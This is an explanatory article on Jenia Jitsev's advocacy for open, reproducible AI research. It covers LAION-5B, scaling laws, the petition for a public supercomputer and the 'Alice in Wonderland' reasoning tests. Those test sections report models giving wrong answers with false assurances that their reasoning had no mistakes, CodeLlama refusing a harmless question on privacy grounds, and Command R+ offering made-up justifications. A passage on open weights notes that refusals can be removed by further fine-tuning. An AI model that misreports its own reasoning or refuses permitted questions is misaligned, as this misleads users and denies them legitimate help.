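# Jenia Jitsev's talks and interviews on LAION, open science and AI

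## LAION and the case for reproducible AI research, from 2021

Jenia Jitsev is a machine-learning researcher who leads the Scalable Learning & Multi-Purpose AI Lab at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in western Germany. He also co-founded and is the scientific lead of LAION, a German non-profit that builds datasets and AI models and gives them away. Since 2021 Jitsev has argued in talks, interviews and co-signed texts that scientists outside the large technology companies must be able to rebuild the most capable AI systems themselves. Otherwise, in his view, they have to take the companies' word for what the systems do.

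Jitsev came to AI from brain research. According to *Jenia Jitsev*, a profile by Helmholtz, the research association to which Jülich belongs, he studied computer science and psychology in Bonn and took a doctorate in Frankfurt. He joined Jülich in 2013 to work on neuroscience and medicine, and moved to its supercomputing centre in 2017. LAION's *Team* page lists him as a founder alongside organisational lead Christoph Schuhmann, engineer Richard Vencu, open-source developer Romain Beaumont and Robert Kaczmarczyk, who works in medical research. Mehdi Cherti, a founding member, is a colleague from Jitsev's lab.

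Jitsev studies foundation models, which are trained once on broad data and then used for many different tasks. Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, uses large general data. On 2 July 2021 Jitsev spoke about it at the second workshop on Machine Learning on HPC Systems, a meeting for people who run machine learning on supercomputers. Recent work already suggested that bigger models, trained with more data and compute, transfer better to new tasks. In his abstract, *Impact of large-scale pre-training on intra- and inter-domain transfer learning*, Jitsev noted that it was unclear how much of this gain depends on how similar the training data is to the new task, which matters a good deal for tasks such as reading medical scans. He wanted to find out through experiments that systematically vary model size, data and compute, which would need supercomputers.

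That is a scientist's wish list, and it doesn't include complaints about companies or secrecy. Jitsev and Cherti made those complaints, and described how LAION began, in *Artificial Intelligence for All!*, a Helmholtz interview from March 2023, so their account of the early motives is retrospective.

### The argument of March 2023

Jitsev began by saying that the striking new abilities of AI models emerge only at very large scale, which requires enormous computing resources, enough data and people who specialise in such training. For a long time, only companies like Google, Meta and OpenAI had all three. (Cherti said that even a comparatively small pre-training run takes 300,000 GPU-hours; LAION's remedy, a petition for a public supercomputer, was the subject of heise's *Open-source AI*.) But the companies worked in private and did not publish their results in a form that other scientists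 could reproduce. Outsiders therefore struggled to verify the reported abilities. They also could not check how a model was made or which data went into it, which Jitsev considered a safety problem.

Jitsev recalled that when OpenAI presented DALL-E, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions, "it was immediately clear to us" that the scientific community should have such a model freely available, to study it properly. He and his colleagues soon found people on the internet with the same aim, among them Schuhmann, a school teacher in Hamburg. LAION's collective account for Falling Walls, a science foundation that gave LAION an award in 2023, matches his. According to that account, OpenAI announced DALL-E in January 2021 without releasing its code, weights or training data, and the future members of LAION began to train an open copy and gather the image data it would need.

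Jitsev's claim that outsiders cannot test closed models goes too far, since in March 2023 anyone could put questions to ChatGPT and count the mistakes. But without the training data and the training recipe, outsiders could not check whether the test questions had been in the training data, or retrain the model with one thing changed to see what had caused a result.

Jitsev has since made this narrower, stronger argument. Jitsev (2024) wrote in *Open foundation models*, the abstract of a talk that September, that the experiments behind scaling laws "critically depend" on open and reproducible pipelines, including the composition of the dataset and the evaluation procedure. In *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open frontier models*, he and the engineer Christian Cyron apply the same reasoning to open-weight models, whose makers publish the finished parameters but often neither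 data nor code. They argue that a model's behaviour depends largely on its training data and methods, and that deducing these influences from the weights alone is extremely difficult, if possible at all. Jitsev therefore proposes a stricter standard, the open foundation model, whose makers publish the weights, training data and training procedure so that others can reproduce all of it.

### Building LAION-5B

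The data had to come first, and LAION got them with the help of another OpenAI model. CLIP learns to judge whether an image and a caption belong together. It consists of two networks: one turns an image into a list of numbers, the other does the same with a text. In training, CLIP receives a large batch of image-caption pairs, and each correction moves the lists of a true pair closer together and those of the wrong pairings further apart. The finished model can then sort images into classes that nobody trained it to recognise. The user writes a caption for every class, and CLIP picks the class whose text vector *c* lies closest to the image vector φ(*x*):

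ŷ = argmax_j φ(x)·c_j

This is zero-shot classification, zero-shot meaning that the model performs a task without having been given examples of it.

OpenAI published trained CLIP models but kept the 400 million image-caption pairs behind them private. LAION's members built an open counterpart from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. They extracted image links and the accompanying text, scored each pair with OpenAI's CLIP and discarded those that did not match. Their first collection, LAION-400M, was as large as OpenAI's. LAION-5B followed in 2022 with 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English, according to the dataset paper, *LAION-5B*. The paper's datasheet lists YFCC, with 100 million images and videos, as the closest open collection in size until then. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION's data, and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave *LAION-5B*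 an Outstanding Paper Award.

In the 2023 interview Jitsev stressed that the work took fairly little human effort and that any research group could repeat it. But the filter was a model whose training data nobody outside OpenAI could inspect. Jitsev conceded that the filter was certainly one reason for the good results, and added that later tests had worked without it, though with a loss of performance that more data might make up. He overstated the case in saying that before LAION "no one knew" what would come of building models on such a large uncurated dataset. The abstract of LAION's own paper credits CLIP and DALL-E with proving that noisy image-text data was useful, and Google had trained a model called ALIGN on 1.8 billion private pairs. LAION was new in letting people outside those companies see the data and run the experiment again.

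### Scaling laws that others can check

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and compute. Most earlier laws relied on private data or covered only language or only images. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) derived laws for CLIP from public data and OpenCLIP, the open reimplementation of CLIP. Jitsev was among the senior authors. The team trained models of five sizes on 80 million, 400 million and 2.32 billion image-text pairs, and varied the length of training so that a model saw 3, 13 or 34 billion samples, including repeats. The largest runs used up to 1,520 accelerators, the chips that do the training calculations, mostly on Jülich's JUWELS Booster. The team did not have enough compute to test every combination, and took only restricted measurements for the two largest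 models.

The errors followed a power law,

E = β·C^α

where *E* is the error, *C* the compute spent on training, and β and α are constants that the researchers fit to the measurements. The exponent α is negative, and the further it lies below zero, the faster the error falls. Cherti and colleagues fitted it for their own models and for three that OpenAI had released. The table gives their exponents, and next to them what each implies: the share of the error that remains after a tenfold increase in compute, which is 10^α.

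| Zero-shot task | α, LAION data | α, OpenAI data | Error left, LAION | Error left, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, ImageNet | −0.11 | −0.16 | 78% | 69% |
| Classification, altered ImageNet sets | −0.13 | −0.24 | 74% | 58% |
| Image retrieval, MS-COCO | −0.08 | −0.05 | 83% | 89% |
| Image retrieval, Flickr30K | −0.19 | −0.10 | 65% | 79% |

OpenAI's models improved more with scale than LAION's at naming what is in a picture, but less at finding the picture that fits a caption. Halving the error on ImageNet, a standard test of photo recognition, would take about 76 times the compute at OpenAI's scaling exponent and about 545 times at LAION's.

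The network designs were identical and the training recipes nearly so. Batch size differed, but when the team varied it, accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 0.5%. Cherti and colleagues therefore suspected the data. The suspicion was reasonable, but they couldn't confirm it because the direct test would be to train OpenCLIP on OpenAI's private pairs, a clear example of the problem Jitsev sees in closed research. OpenAI's side of the comparison also rests on just three models, which are few points for estimating a slope.

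The study also supports the claim in the interview that models trained on free data did about as well in zero-shot tests as those of closed vendors, though LAION's model was trained on nearly six times as many image-text pairs as OpenAI's. At equal model size, LAION's model scored 75.2% on ImageNet and OpenAI's scored 75.5%. On MS-COCO retrieval, LAION's scored 71.1% and OpenAI's 61.1%. LAION's best ImageNet result, 78.0%, came from a larger model.

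Jitsev spoke about data and supercomputers at *The 4th workshop on Neural Scaling Laws* in New Orleans on 2 December 2022, in a talk titled "Supercomputers, supercommunities --> superintelligence? Kind of."

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Jitsev said in the interview that abilities already measurable in small models improve steadily with scale. He added that entirely new abilities can appear suddenly in large models, with no trace of them in small or medium-sized ones.

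Some of these jumps come from how researchers score the test. If a task takes ten steps and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is *p*^10. As *p* rises evenly with scale from 0.5 through 0.7 to 0.9, the share of correct answers goes from 0.1% to 3% and then to 35%. Scoring only whole answers therefore makes the ability seem to appear suddenly, even though accuracy on each step rises steadily. Measurements on language models fit this explanation. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, an Apple study of models with up to 17 billion parameters, reports that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law on several popular tests, provided the ratio of training text to model size stays fixed.

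Jitsev's own results also point to smooth scaling. Where the OpenCLIP curves flattened, the models had not trained long enough to benefit from more data. With short training, the two smallest models did no better on a dataset of 2 billion pairs than on one of 400 million, but they clearly did better when trained on 34 billion samples.

This weakens Jitsev's strong wording that the new functions are "not there at all" in smaller models. It also somewhat weakens the first step of the argument for large public experiments, because if small models show the beginnings of an ability, a university can study part of it cheaply. Large runs are still needed to check whether the extrapolation holds. Nor does this rule out sudden abilities altogether. A user who needs all ten steps right still sees a leap from 3% to 35%, and a smooth curve for one measure does not guarantee one for every task.

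Jitsev's group has since made such extrapolation into a method. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025), which Jitsev co-authored, uses scaling laws to decide which of two training procedures is better. The usual way is to train one model with each and compare the scores, which can mislead. Suppose that at compute C₀ procedure A has an error of 40% and B has 45%, but A's scaling exponent is −0.11 and B's is −0.16. The curves cross where (C/C₀)^0.05 = 45/40, at roughly ten times C₀, and beyond that point B has the lower error. A laboratory that compared them only at C₀ would choose the wrong procedure for a training run larger than that.

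Nezhurina and colleagues therefore measured both procedures, CLIP and MaMMUT, densely over a wide span of model sizes and training lengths. MaMMUT trains a model to write captions as well as to match them to images. It improved more with scale than CLIP did, and the ranking stayed the same across several tasks and open datasets. The largest model they single out, openMaMMUT-L/14, reached 80.3% on ImageNet after 12.8 billion samples. The 2022 model had reached 78.0% with a larger image network and 34 billion samples. Because the new model used a different dataset as well as a different procedure, comparing the two scores cannot show which change helped. Curves that vary one factor at a time can show this, but outsiders can draw them only if they have the data.

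### The abuse material in LAION-5B

On 15 December 2023, Jitsev was on the programme of CERC in Autonomous AI Lab's *The 6th workshop on Neural Scaling Laws* (2023) for a talk on open-source foundation models and a panel on the benefits and risks of open-source AI. Four days later, LAION responded to press reports that its main dataset contained links to child sexual abuse material.

The finding came from the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse. David Thiel, its chief technologist, told Tech Policy Press that he had worked mostly on analysing social media platforms. Thiel (2023) examined LAION-5B in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported finding hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse, meaning images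 that child-protection organisations had already identified.

LAION (2023) replied that its datasets contain only links to the public web, not images, and that it had developed its own filters. The first point is true but doesn't help much, because anyone training on LAION-5B has to download the images. Thiel told the news site 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full set had abuse material, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to prevent it. As for the filters, 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders showed they were aware of the risk. It reported that one reply to a researcher on LAION's Discord server said the team had tried to eliminate such things "but there's no guarantee all of them are out."

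LAION took the dataset offline. On 30 August 2024 LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after work with the Observatory, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. The partners supplied lists of links and of image hashes, digital fingerprints that let a program recognise a picture without anyone having to look at it. LAION removed 2,236 matching links, The Decoder reported, including the 1,008 from Stanford's report, and 5.5 billion pairs remain. Many of the removed links were probably dead already. Jitsev commented on X that this was the first web-scale dataset of its kind "thoroughly cleaned" of links to suspected abuse material known to the partners. The limit to known material matters because a hash list finds only what somebody has already reported. Jitsev's comment did not address whether LAION should have published the original as it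 did.

For defenders of open data, the episode comes close to proving their point. Jitsev had said in March 2023 that outsiders must be able to check which data go into a model, and nine months later an outsider checked LAION-5B and found links to suspected child sexual abuse material. No outsider could have run the same search on OpenAI's 400 million pairs. Closed collections from the same web may hold the same material, and LAION-5B may look worse only because people can inspect it. Openness also helped with the repair, since anyone who holds a derivative of LAION-5B can compare it with the new release and delete whatever the new release leaves out. Knowing Machines, a project that investigates training data, used the open access to produce an account of LAION-5B's contents for a general audience.

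Critics answer that the same openness spread the links. In PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), Thiel argues that a scrape of the entire internet belonged in a research operation, if anywhere, and should not have been released as open source "without a lot more rigorous attention". The check came more than a year after release, when LAION could no longer recall the copies. LAION also could not hold users to its statement that the data were for research only. PetaPixel notes that Google has confirmed using LAION data for the first version of its image generator, Imagen. The Observatory had only blunt remedies for the models. According to Fortune (2023), it advised anyone with a training set built from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned, and legitimate platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion for download. The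 company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face only around the time of the cleaned release.

The critics have the stronger argument on timing. LAION could have asked the child-protection organisations for their lists before publishing LAION-5B, and the checks of 2024 show that the matching was feasible. Doing this earlier would not have made research on the dataset less reproducible. The critics' other demand, to confine such data to a research operation, conflicts more with Jitsev's programme. Vetted laboratories could still repeat one another's experiments under such a rule, but LAION, which began as a school teacher in Hamburg and a few acquaintances from the internet, would probably not have been among them.

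## The call for a public AI supercomputer, from 2023

LAION's researchers trained their models on computing time they had applied for at public centres, and by 2023 those machines were too small for what they wanted to do next. On 29 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4, LAION published a petition for a public supercomputer that could train models of that size. Jitsev wrote it with Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and Huu Nguyen, a LAION volunteer who heads the company Ontocord. The wording is therefore not necessarily Jitsev's.

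### What the petitioners wanted

Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research* that universities, government agencies and whole countries increasingly rely on AI from a few large companies that operate with little transparency or public accountability. They therefore call on the EU, the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and other willing countries to fund an international research facility with at least 100,000 state-of-the-art accelerators. Specialists in machine learning and supercomputing would run it, and democratically elected institutions would oversee it. They model the proposal on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly.

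The facility would give researchers open-source models comparable to GPT-4, together with the training data, which a company's API (an interface for sending a model questions and receiving answers) doesn't provide. Small firms could adapt the models for their own purposes and keep control of the result. The facility would also have AI safety labs with graded security levels, like those of biological laboratories, where recognised experts would do high-risk work and prepare countermeasures.

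One comment on openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) appears under the name of Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher in Oregon. The commenter supports a facility of this kind but objects that the petition oversells large language models, whose lack of truthfulness makes them unfit for most uses. Other commenters asked what data the facility would train on, and several accused LAION of living off copyrighted work. The petitioners had not addressed either point.

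### The case against a pause

The petition was also a reply to the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, which a week earlier had called for a pause of at least six months in the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Schuhmann and his co-authors call this understandable but untenable. They argue that companies and states would continue in secret while public researchers lost the ability to examine advanced systems, so a pause would damage safety as well as progress. On the petition site, openPetition, they used harsher words, calling the proposal "misguided" and warning of "potentially malicious" actors. Schuhmann told Smith (2023), in *‘Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI’*, that legislating a slowdown was "a lost battle", because companies like OpenAI would continue their research even if they could not release the results.

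The argument over a pause depends largely on whether anyone could check that the companies had stopped. The institute had asked for a verifiable pause that covered all the key actors, and Jitsev's explanation to Hahn in *Top researchers on the AI Act* suggests that inspectors could find the largest training runs. He said that a model of GPT-4's size needs one powerful machine in one place, because the chips exchange data constantly and links between distant sites would slow the training many times over. Hahn cites an estimate of 25,000 GPUs for GPT-4. A site like that is hard to hide, since it needs a great deal of electricity and a very large order of specialised chips. The petitioners' argument is stronger for smaller experiments and work on better algorithms, which a company can continue unseen.

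Their other claim, that public scrutiny would suffer, is weaker. The proposed pause applied only to systems beyond GPT-4, and no public laboratory was close to training one, so LAION's own research could have continued. Even an open copy of GPT-4, which LAION wanted to build first, would have stayed within the limit.

A government could adopt both proposals by funding a laboratory and restricting the largest private experiments. Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023), a sympathetic commentary, presents the petition as an alternative to the moratorium but also describes public AI as something states should build in addition to regulating companies.

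### How large a machine?

In April 2023 Jitsev told heise that only large machines such as Jülich's JUWELS or Summit, at the Oak Ridge laboratory in the US, allow AI research at the scales where it gets exciting. But even these were too small compared with what the industrial labs had. He considered public supercomputers of sufficient size the only way to secure independent and transparent research.

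A comparatively small pre-training run takes 300,000 GPU-hours by Cherti's figure, or about 34 years on one GPU (300,000 / 8,760). JUWELS has about 4,000 GPUs and could finish the run in 75 hours (300,000 / 4,000) if it ran nothing else. A group with a twentieth of the machine would need about two months. The petitioners asked for 25 times as many chips as JUWELS has, enough to finish the same run in three hours.

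So Cherti's example doesn't justify a machine of that size. GPT-4 comes closer to justifying one. Hahn reports estimates that its training took several weeks on about 25,000 A100s, the type of GPU in JUWELS. If "several" means eight, JUWELS would have needed 8 × 25,000 / 4,000 = 50 weeks, again with no other users. A research programme would also need more than one run. Jitsev told Hahn that the machine should ideally have up to 100,000 GPUs so that several groups could run large experiments in parallel.

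Only the hardware would have to be in one place. Jitsev wanted research groups to apply for time as they do at an ordinary computing centre, with priority for large joint projects. BigScience had set a precedent when many groups jointly trained the language model BLOOM on a single French supercomputer, Jean Zay.

The single-site requirement has loosened since. *BOOM*, Ciccone's slides on training language models across public supercomputers, describes a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for, say, 100 steps before the sites combine their changes. This requires a hundredth as many exchanges as synchronising after every step, and compressing the updates further reduces the data exchanged. A team had already trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, this way. Ciccone's model has 14 billion parameters. Its first training stage ran for 21 days on 400 GPUs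 of a single Spanish machine, and the multi-site stage was still being tested. Both models are small by industry standards, so Jitsev may still be right that the largest ones need a single site.

Ciccone also lists obstacles that a bigger machine would not remove. Users of public centres compete in queues, and jobs must stop after one to three days. Maintenance is frequent because the teams are understaffed, and compute nodes usually lack internet access. A dedicated AI facility could set different rules, which is perhaps a better argument for building one than the number of chips it would have.

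LAION's cost estimates varied. Schuhmann told Hahn that a machine with 25,000 GPUs would cost around €2 billion. At that price, 100,000 GPUs would cost €8 billion, but he told Smith the same spring that governments would need to invest $1–5 billion. Jitsev compared the expected return to that from Linux, a free operating system that many companies have built businesses on and now help fund. Taxpayers would pay first, and companies would later earn money by adapting open models to difficult special cases.

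Jitsev was also more careful than Schuhmann about what it would take to copy GPT-4. Schuhmann thought researchers could infer enough from published models. Jitsev told heise that OpenAI had quite certainly used a mixture of experts, a design in which only parts of the network process each input, but that everything else was speculation.

### Open models and their risks

On 28 April 2023, while the European Parliament was negotiating the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, LAION sent *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* to about nine members. Jitsev is among the named supporters. The signatories asked for rules in proportion to risk, exemptions for open-source models where appropriate, and public supercomputers on which researchers could test the highest-risk systems in a sealed-off environment. They also wanted Parliament to reconsider the term "general purpose AI". Jitsev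 complained to Hahn that the draft's definition already covered a large part of existing applications, including image analysis systems.

On 21 September, LAION followed with a second letter, *Recommendations to the EU Parliament regarding the EU AI Act*, which Jitsev also supported by name. Its first argument is scientific reproducibility, which fits his work closely. The letter goes further than the first in asking Parliament to distinctly favour open-source models and to regulate applications instead of the underlying models. It also describes open models as "inherently safer" than closed ones.

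Jitsev signed a more cautious text that autumn, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, where he is listed 47th of 1,821 signatories. The signatories concede that malicious people can abuse open models and that careless developers can deploy them badly, but they argue that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer overall. They reject the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection against large-scale harm. This position is easier to defend than "inherently safer", but it leaves open which models, if any, are too dangerous to release.

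The main difficulty is that nobody can withdraw published weights. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can block certain requests or switch the model off. Once it has published the weights, copies stay on other people's computers, as they did with LAION-5B. The September letter compares open models with Linux, whose large community finds and repairs flaws. The comparison works for finding flaws but less well for repairing them, because a Linux user wants the repaired version, whereas someone who wants help with a cyberattack will keep the old model.

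Safeguards are a related problem. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train it a little further until it stops refusing. Jitsev told Hahn that open research would produce a foundation model for AI safety, able to analyse other models and detect threats in time. This could help a developer decide whether to release a model, but it would not disable a copy that an attacker already has. Schuhmann's answer to Smith was that most people would use AI for protection, just as most internet users have an interest in stopping computer viruses. That is plausible where defenders can repair a weakness quickly, but less reassuring where one successful attack could do enormous damage, and neither Jitsev nor Schuhmann has shown which kind of case will be more common.

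More public compute might also speed up the race. LAION put "keeping up the progress tempo" in the petition's title, so faster progress was part of the aim. One opponent on the petition site cited a survey by AI Impacts, a research group, and wrote that half of machine-learning researchers see at least a 10% chance of an AI-induced existential catastrophe. Schuhmann replied that models would get more powerful anyway. The leading company would indeed learn little from an open copy of last year's best model, but its competitors would learn a good deal. Researchers at a facility with four times the chips estimated for GPT-4 would also probably have done more than copy existing models.

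The petition's proposal for safety labs is hard to reconcile with its call for openness. If a model is dangerous enough to need a secured lab, publishing its weights defeats the purpose of the lab. If the lab withholds the weights, outside researchers have to trust its findings, which is what Jitsev objects to at OpenAI. The petitioners wanted the results of safety research to be public, but results without the model are not reproducible in his sense. They also relied on "broad scientific consensus" to identify developments that call for countermeasures, but researchers often don't have a consensus on AI safety.

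The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, has its own plan for a "CERN for AI" and would decide on openness case by case. This means there is no guarantee that everyone can rebuild everything, and somebody has to make each decision. The petitioners also need someone to decide which work goes into the secured labs. However, they would publish unless there was a strong reason not to, while a model's developers could not count on publication under CFG's plan.

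### What Europe built

The petition collected 3,627 signatures but failed. openPetition's timeline lists it as submitted on 1 June 2023, four weeks before the collection closed, but according to a note on the same page, the petitioner never submitted it.

The idea did better in February 2025, when Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced AI "gigafactories" and called the partnership behind them "akin to a CERN for AI". European Interest's *EU’ InvestAI initiative will position Europe as a leader in AI* puts each of them at around 100,000 chips, the same number as in the petition. The Commission may not have got the figure from LAION, since anyone planning a large cluster at the time might have arrived at it. The gigafactories are partnerships with private companies, whereas LAION had asked for a public facility. When the EU opened the bidding for up to seven of them in July 2026,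 only about €1 billion of the planned €30 billion was committed, according to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. The chips will be American, a weakness that LAION's supercomputer would very likely have shared, because even the owner of an open model depends on the company that makes the hardware.

Jülich now has a much larger machine. JUPITER has 6,000 nodes with four Nvidia chips each, according to Jülich's slides in Regione Emilia-Romagna's *AI Factories and High Performance Computing*. That makes 24,000 chips, six times as many as in JUWELS and about a quarter of what the petitioners wanted, though the chips are newer and faster. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, chose the site in 2022, before the petition, so the petition did not lead to JUPITER.

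Astrid Lambrecht, who chairs Jülich's board, is too optimistic when she argues in Helmholtz's *Keeping up with the US and China* that JUPITER lets Europe train the largest AI models independently and compete "on an equal footing". The American company xAI has a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, according to Ciccone's slides, more than eight times as many as JUPITER, which also serves climate research, materials science and medicine. Reviewers allocate JUPITER's time on scientific merit, and companies that use it must publish their results, which is close to what Jitsev had asked for. An attached JUPITER AI Factory helps start-ups and smaller firms develop AI applications. Its budget, about €55 million according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Europe's AI Booster*, is a small fraction of the sums Schuhmann had in mind.

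The nearest thing to the petition's research programme is OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, companies and computing centres that is building open language models for all official EU languages. *open-sci-ref-0.01* (Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues, 2025) lists Jitsev as a member of the OpenEuroLLM team. It presents a set of reference models with 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters, trained on eight open datasets so that others can compare their own models and data against them. OpenEuroLLM (2025) credits Jitsev with supervising the project, obtaining the compute, designing the experiments and carrying out a major part of the training runs. Since 2026 he has also co-directed a new research unit in North Rhine-Westphalia that concentrates on open foundation models (idw, *ELLIS Approves New AI Unit in NRW*, 2026).

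One result of the reference study complicates the case for ever more compute. A model the team trained on a largely English dataset did better on a multilingual knowledge test than EuroLLM-1.7B, whose developers had used about four times as much compute and deliberately included the tested languages. Better data apparently outweighed the additional compute. The team needed many training runs to find this out, so the result supports Jitsev's call for public experiments more than the call for one enormous machine.

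In December 2025 the consortium received over 10 million GPU-hours on four public supercomputers, including JUPITER. That is enough for 33 runs of the size Cherti described, and equals about 17 days on all of JUPITER or four days on the machine LAION had proposed. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) describes securing more compute for the final models as a significant remaining challenge, and announces an 8-billion-parameter model, with a larger one to follow. LAION also helped build MixtureVitae, a dataset of permissively licensed material, which partly answers the petition's critics on copyright. According to the consortium, it matches or outperforms strong datasets without that restriction.

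### Who publishes the strongest open models

In late 2026 the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies. On 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The French company Mistral had released the weights of a trillion-parameter model in October, according to The Next Web. A strong open-weight model evidently does not require a public supercomputer. There were already signs of this in 2023, when The Decoder's *LAION releases new open source models and calls for EU regulations* noted that Meta was publishing its Llama models while pursuing a commercial strategy.

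This is a mixed result for the petitioners, who worried about dependence. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that uncritically adopting Chinese models would merely replace one dependency with another, and puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at 5–6%, against roughly 75% for the US. But a university that has downloaded a model is less exposed to its maker than one using a service through an API, because Moonshot cannot alter or withdraw the downloaded copy. Critics of open weights worry about this permanence, but here it protects the user. The university would still depend on Moonshot for the next version, whose weights the company may decide not to release.

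Open weights also fall short of Jitsev's standard, which includes the training data and procedure. Meeting that standard doesn't strictly require governments. The reference study builds on earlier fully open models such as OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. However, private donors and companies can withdraw, and few have a reason to pay for the dozens of comparison runs that Jitsev's research needs. Public money is easier to justify for those runs than for a contest to build the strongest model. Ciccone points to academic teams that have trained open multilingual models with up to 70 billion parameters, about a fourteenth the size of Mistral's.

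## The Alice in Wonderland tests of language models, from 2024

Jitsev wants outsiders to be able to check what companies claim about their models. In 2024 he did some of this checking with Marianna Nezhurina and Mehdi Cherti from Jülich and Lucia Cipolina-Kun from the University of Bristol. They told dozens of language models how many brothers and sisters a girl called Alice has, then asked how many sisters her brother has.

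The Alice in Wonderland (AIW) problem, as the researchers named it, is to work out how many sisters Alice's brother has, given how many brothers and sisters Alice has. If she has four brothers and one sister, each brother has two sisters, Alice and her sister. If Alice has M sisters, the answer is always M + 1, and the number of brothers doesn't matter. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) recount in *Alice in Wonderland* that they started from olympiad problems for children aged seven to ten and looked for something easier still. They expected most models to solve it, but most got the first case they tried, with four brothers and one sister, wrong.

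### Changing only the numbers

One wrong answer proves little, since a language model may answer the same question differently the next time. The team measured how often each model was right, and whether that rate changed when they altered irrelevant details. Their structure-preserving variations changed the numbers and the order in which brothers and sisters appear, but kept the logic and difficulty the same. Besides four brothers and one sister (answer 2), the main variations were four sisters and one brother (5), two sisters and four brothers (3), and three brothers and six sisters (7). The team chose them so that a model was unlikely to reach the right answer through a single random calculation with the two numbers in the question. The one exception is four sisters and one brother, where 4 + 1 gives the correct answer, 5.

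The researchers combined each variation with three kinds of instruction: solve the problem, think carefully and double-check first, or output nothing but the answer. They ran every combination at least 30 times per model. If a model is right with probability *p*, the standard error of the measured rate over *n* trials is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which is at most 0.09 for 30 trials. A gap of ten percentage points could be luck, but a jump from near 0% to near 100% could not.

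The version published in the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), also describes three easier control questions. Each keeps the opening about Alice's N brothers and M sisters and changes only what follows.

| Control question | Answer | Operation it tests |
|---|---|---|
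| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | Understanding the family |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Adding |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Counting Alice as a girl |

Models that scored close to zero on the AIW problem mostly did well on all three, and the fluctuations largely disappeared. The models could evidently read the numbers, add them and count Alice among the girls. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models failed to recognise the same structure across instances.

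The three controls don't fully support that, because none of them requires counting Alice as one of her brother's sisters, the step that makes the AIW problem awkward. The models may have left her out, which would fit their most frequent answer on the hard variations, M. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the same model would count her with one pair of numbers and leave her out with another.

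### The models of 2023 and 2024

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave the clearest example. It was right nearly every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost never when she had four sisters and one brother. The two questions differ only in that the numbers are swapped, and the difference in accuracy appeared under all three instructions, with 60 trials for each variation. GPT-4 was not just adding the numbers, because that would have given the correct answer in the case it got wrong.

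GPT-4 averaged 48% over the four variations, so a reader who saw only the average might expect it to be right about half the time on any version of the question. GPT-4o (May 2024) averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) averaged 51%. In Helmholtz's *AI study reveals dramatic LLMs reasoning breakdown* (July 2024), the Jülich press office put GPT-4o slightly above 60%. Most other models scored far lower. Command R+, which Cohere was advertising for business use, solved none of the variations.

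Many models gave justifications for their wrong answers. Claude 3 Opus gave wrong answers along with an assurance that there were "no mistakes in the reasoning". Command R+ justified its numbers by citing non-binary gender and inclusion, and a version of CodeLlama refused to answer because the question supposedly violated somebody's privacy. Asking the models to check their work rarely helped. Taking a majority vote over many attempts didn't help either, because on the hard variations most attempts gave the same wrong number.

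The team also wrote a harder problem about cousins, AIW+, which takes care to solve but requires only addition and subtraction. In one version, Alice has a sister and a brother. Her mother's childless sister has six nephews and nieces, including Alice and her siblings, so Alice has three cousins on that side. Her father's brother has five nephews and nieces, again including those three, and two sons of his own, which makes four more cousins and a total of seven. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus all averaged below 20% on AIW+.

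The same models scored highly on standard benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad test of school and university knowledge. An extreme case was NuminaMath-7B, a small model that won a competition for mathematical AI in July 2024 by solving 29 of 50 olympiad-level problems. It was almost always wrong on the AIW problem. Nezhurina and colleagues see this as contradicting the claim that it can do olympiad mathematics. But the competition problems were private, so the model very probably solved those 29 without having seen them in training. A better conclusion is that solving hard problems of one kind did not guarantee solving easy ones of another.

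### "Complete breakdown"

Jitsev told the Jülich press office that the team was being "overwhelmed by discussions and inquiries". He called the study's insights into the actual abilities of language models extremely important, and said researchers now had to find out how and why basic reasoning fails on such easy problems.

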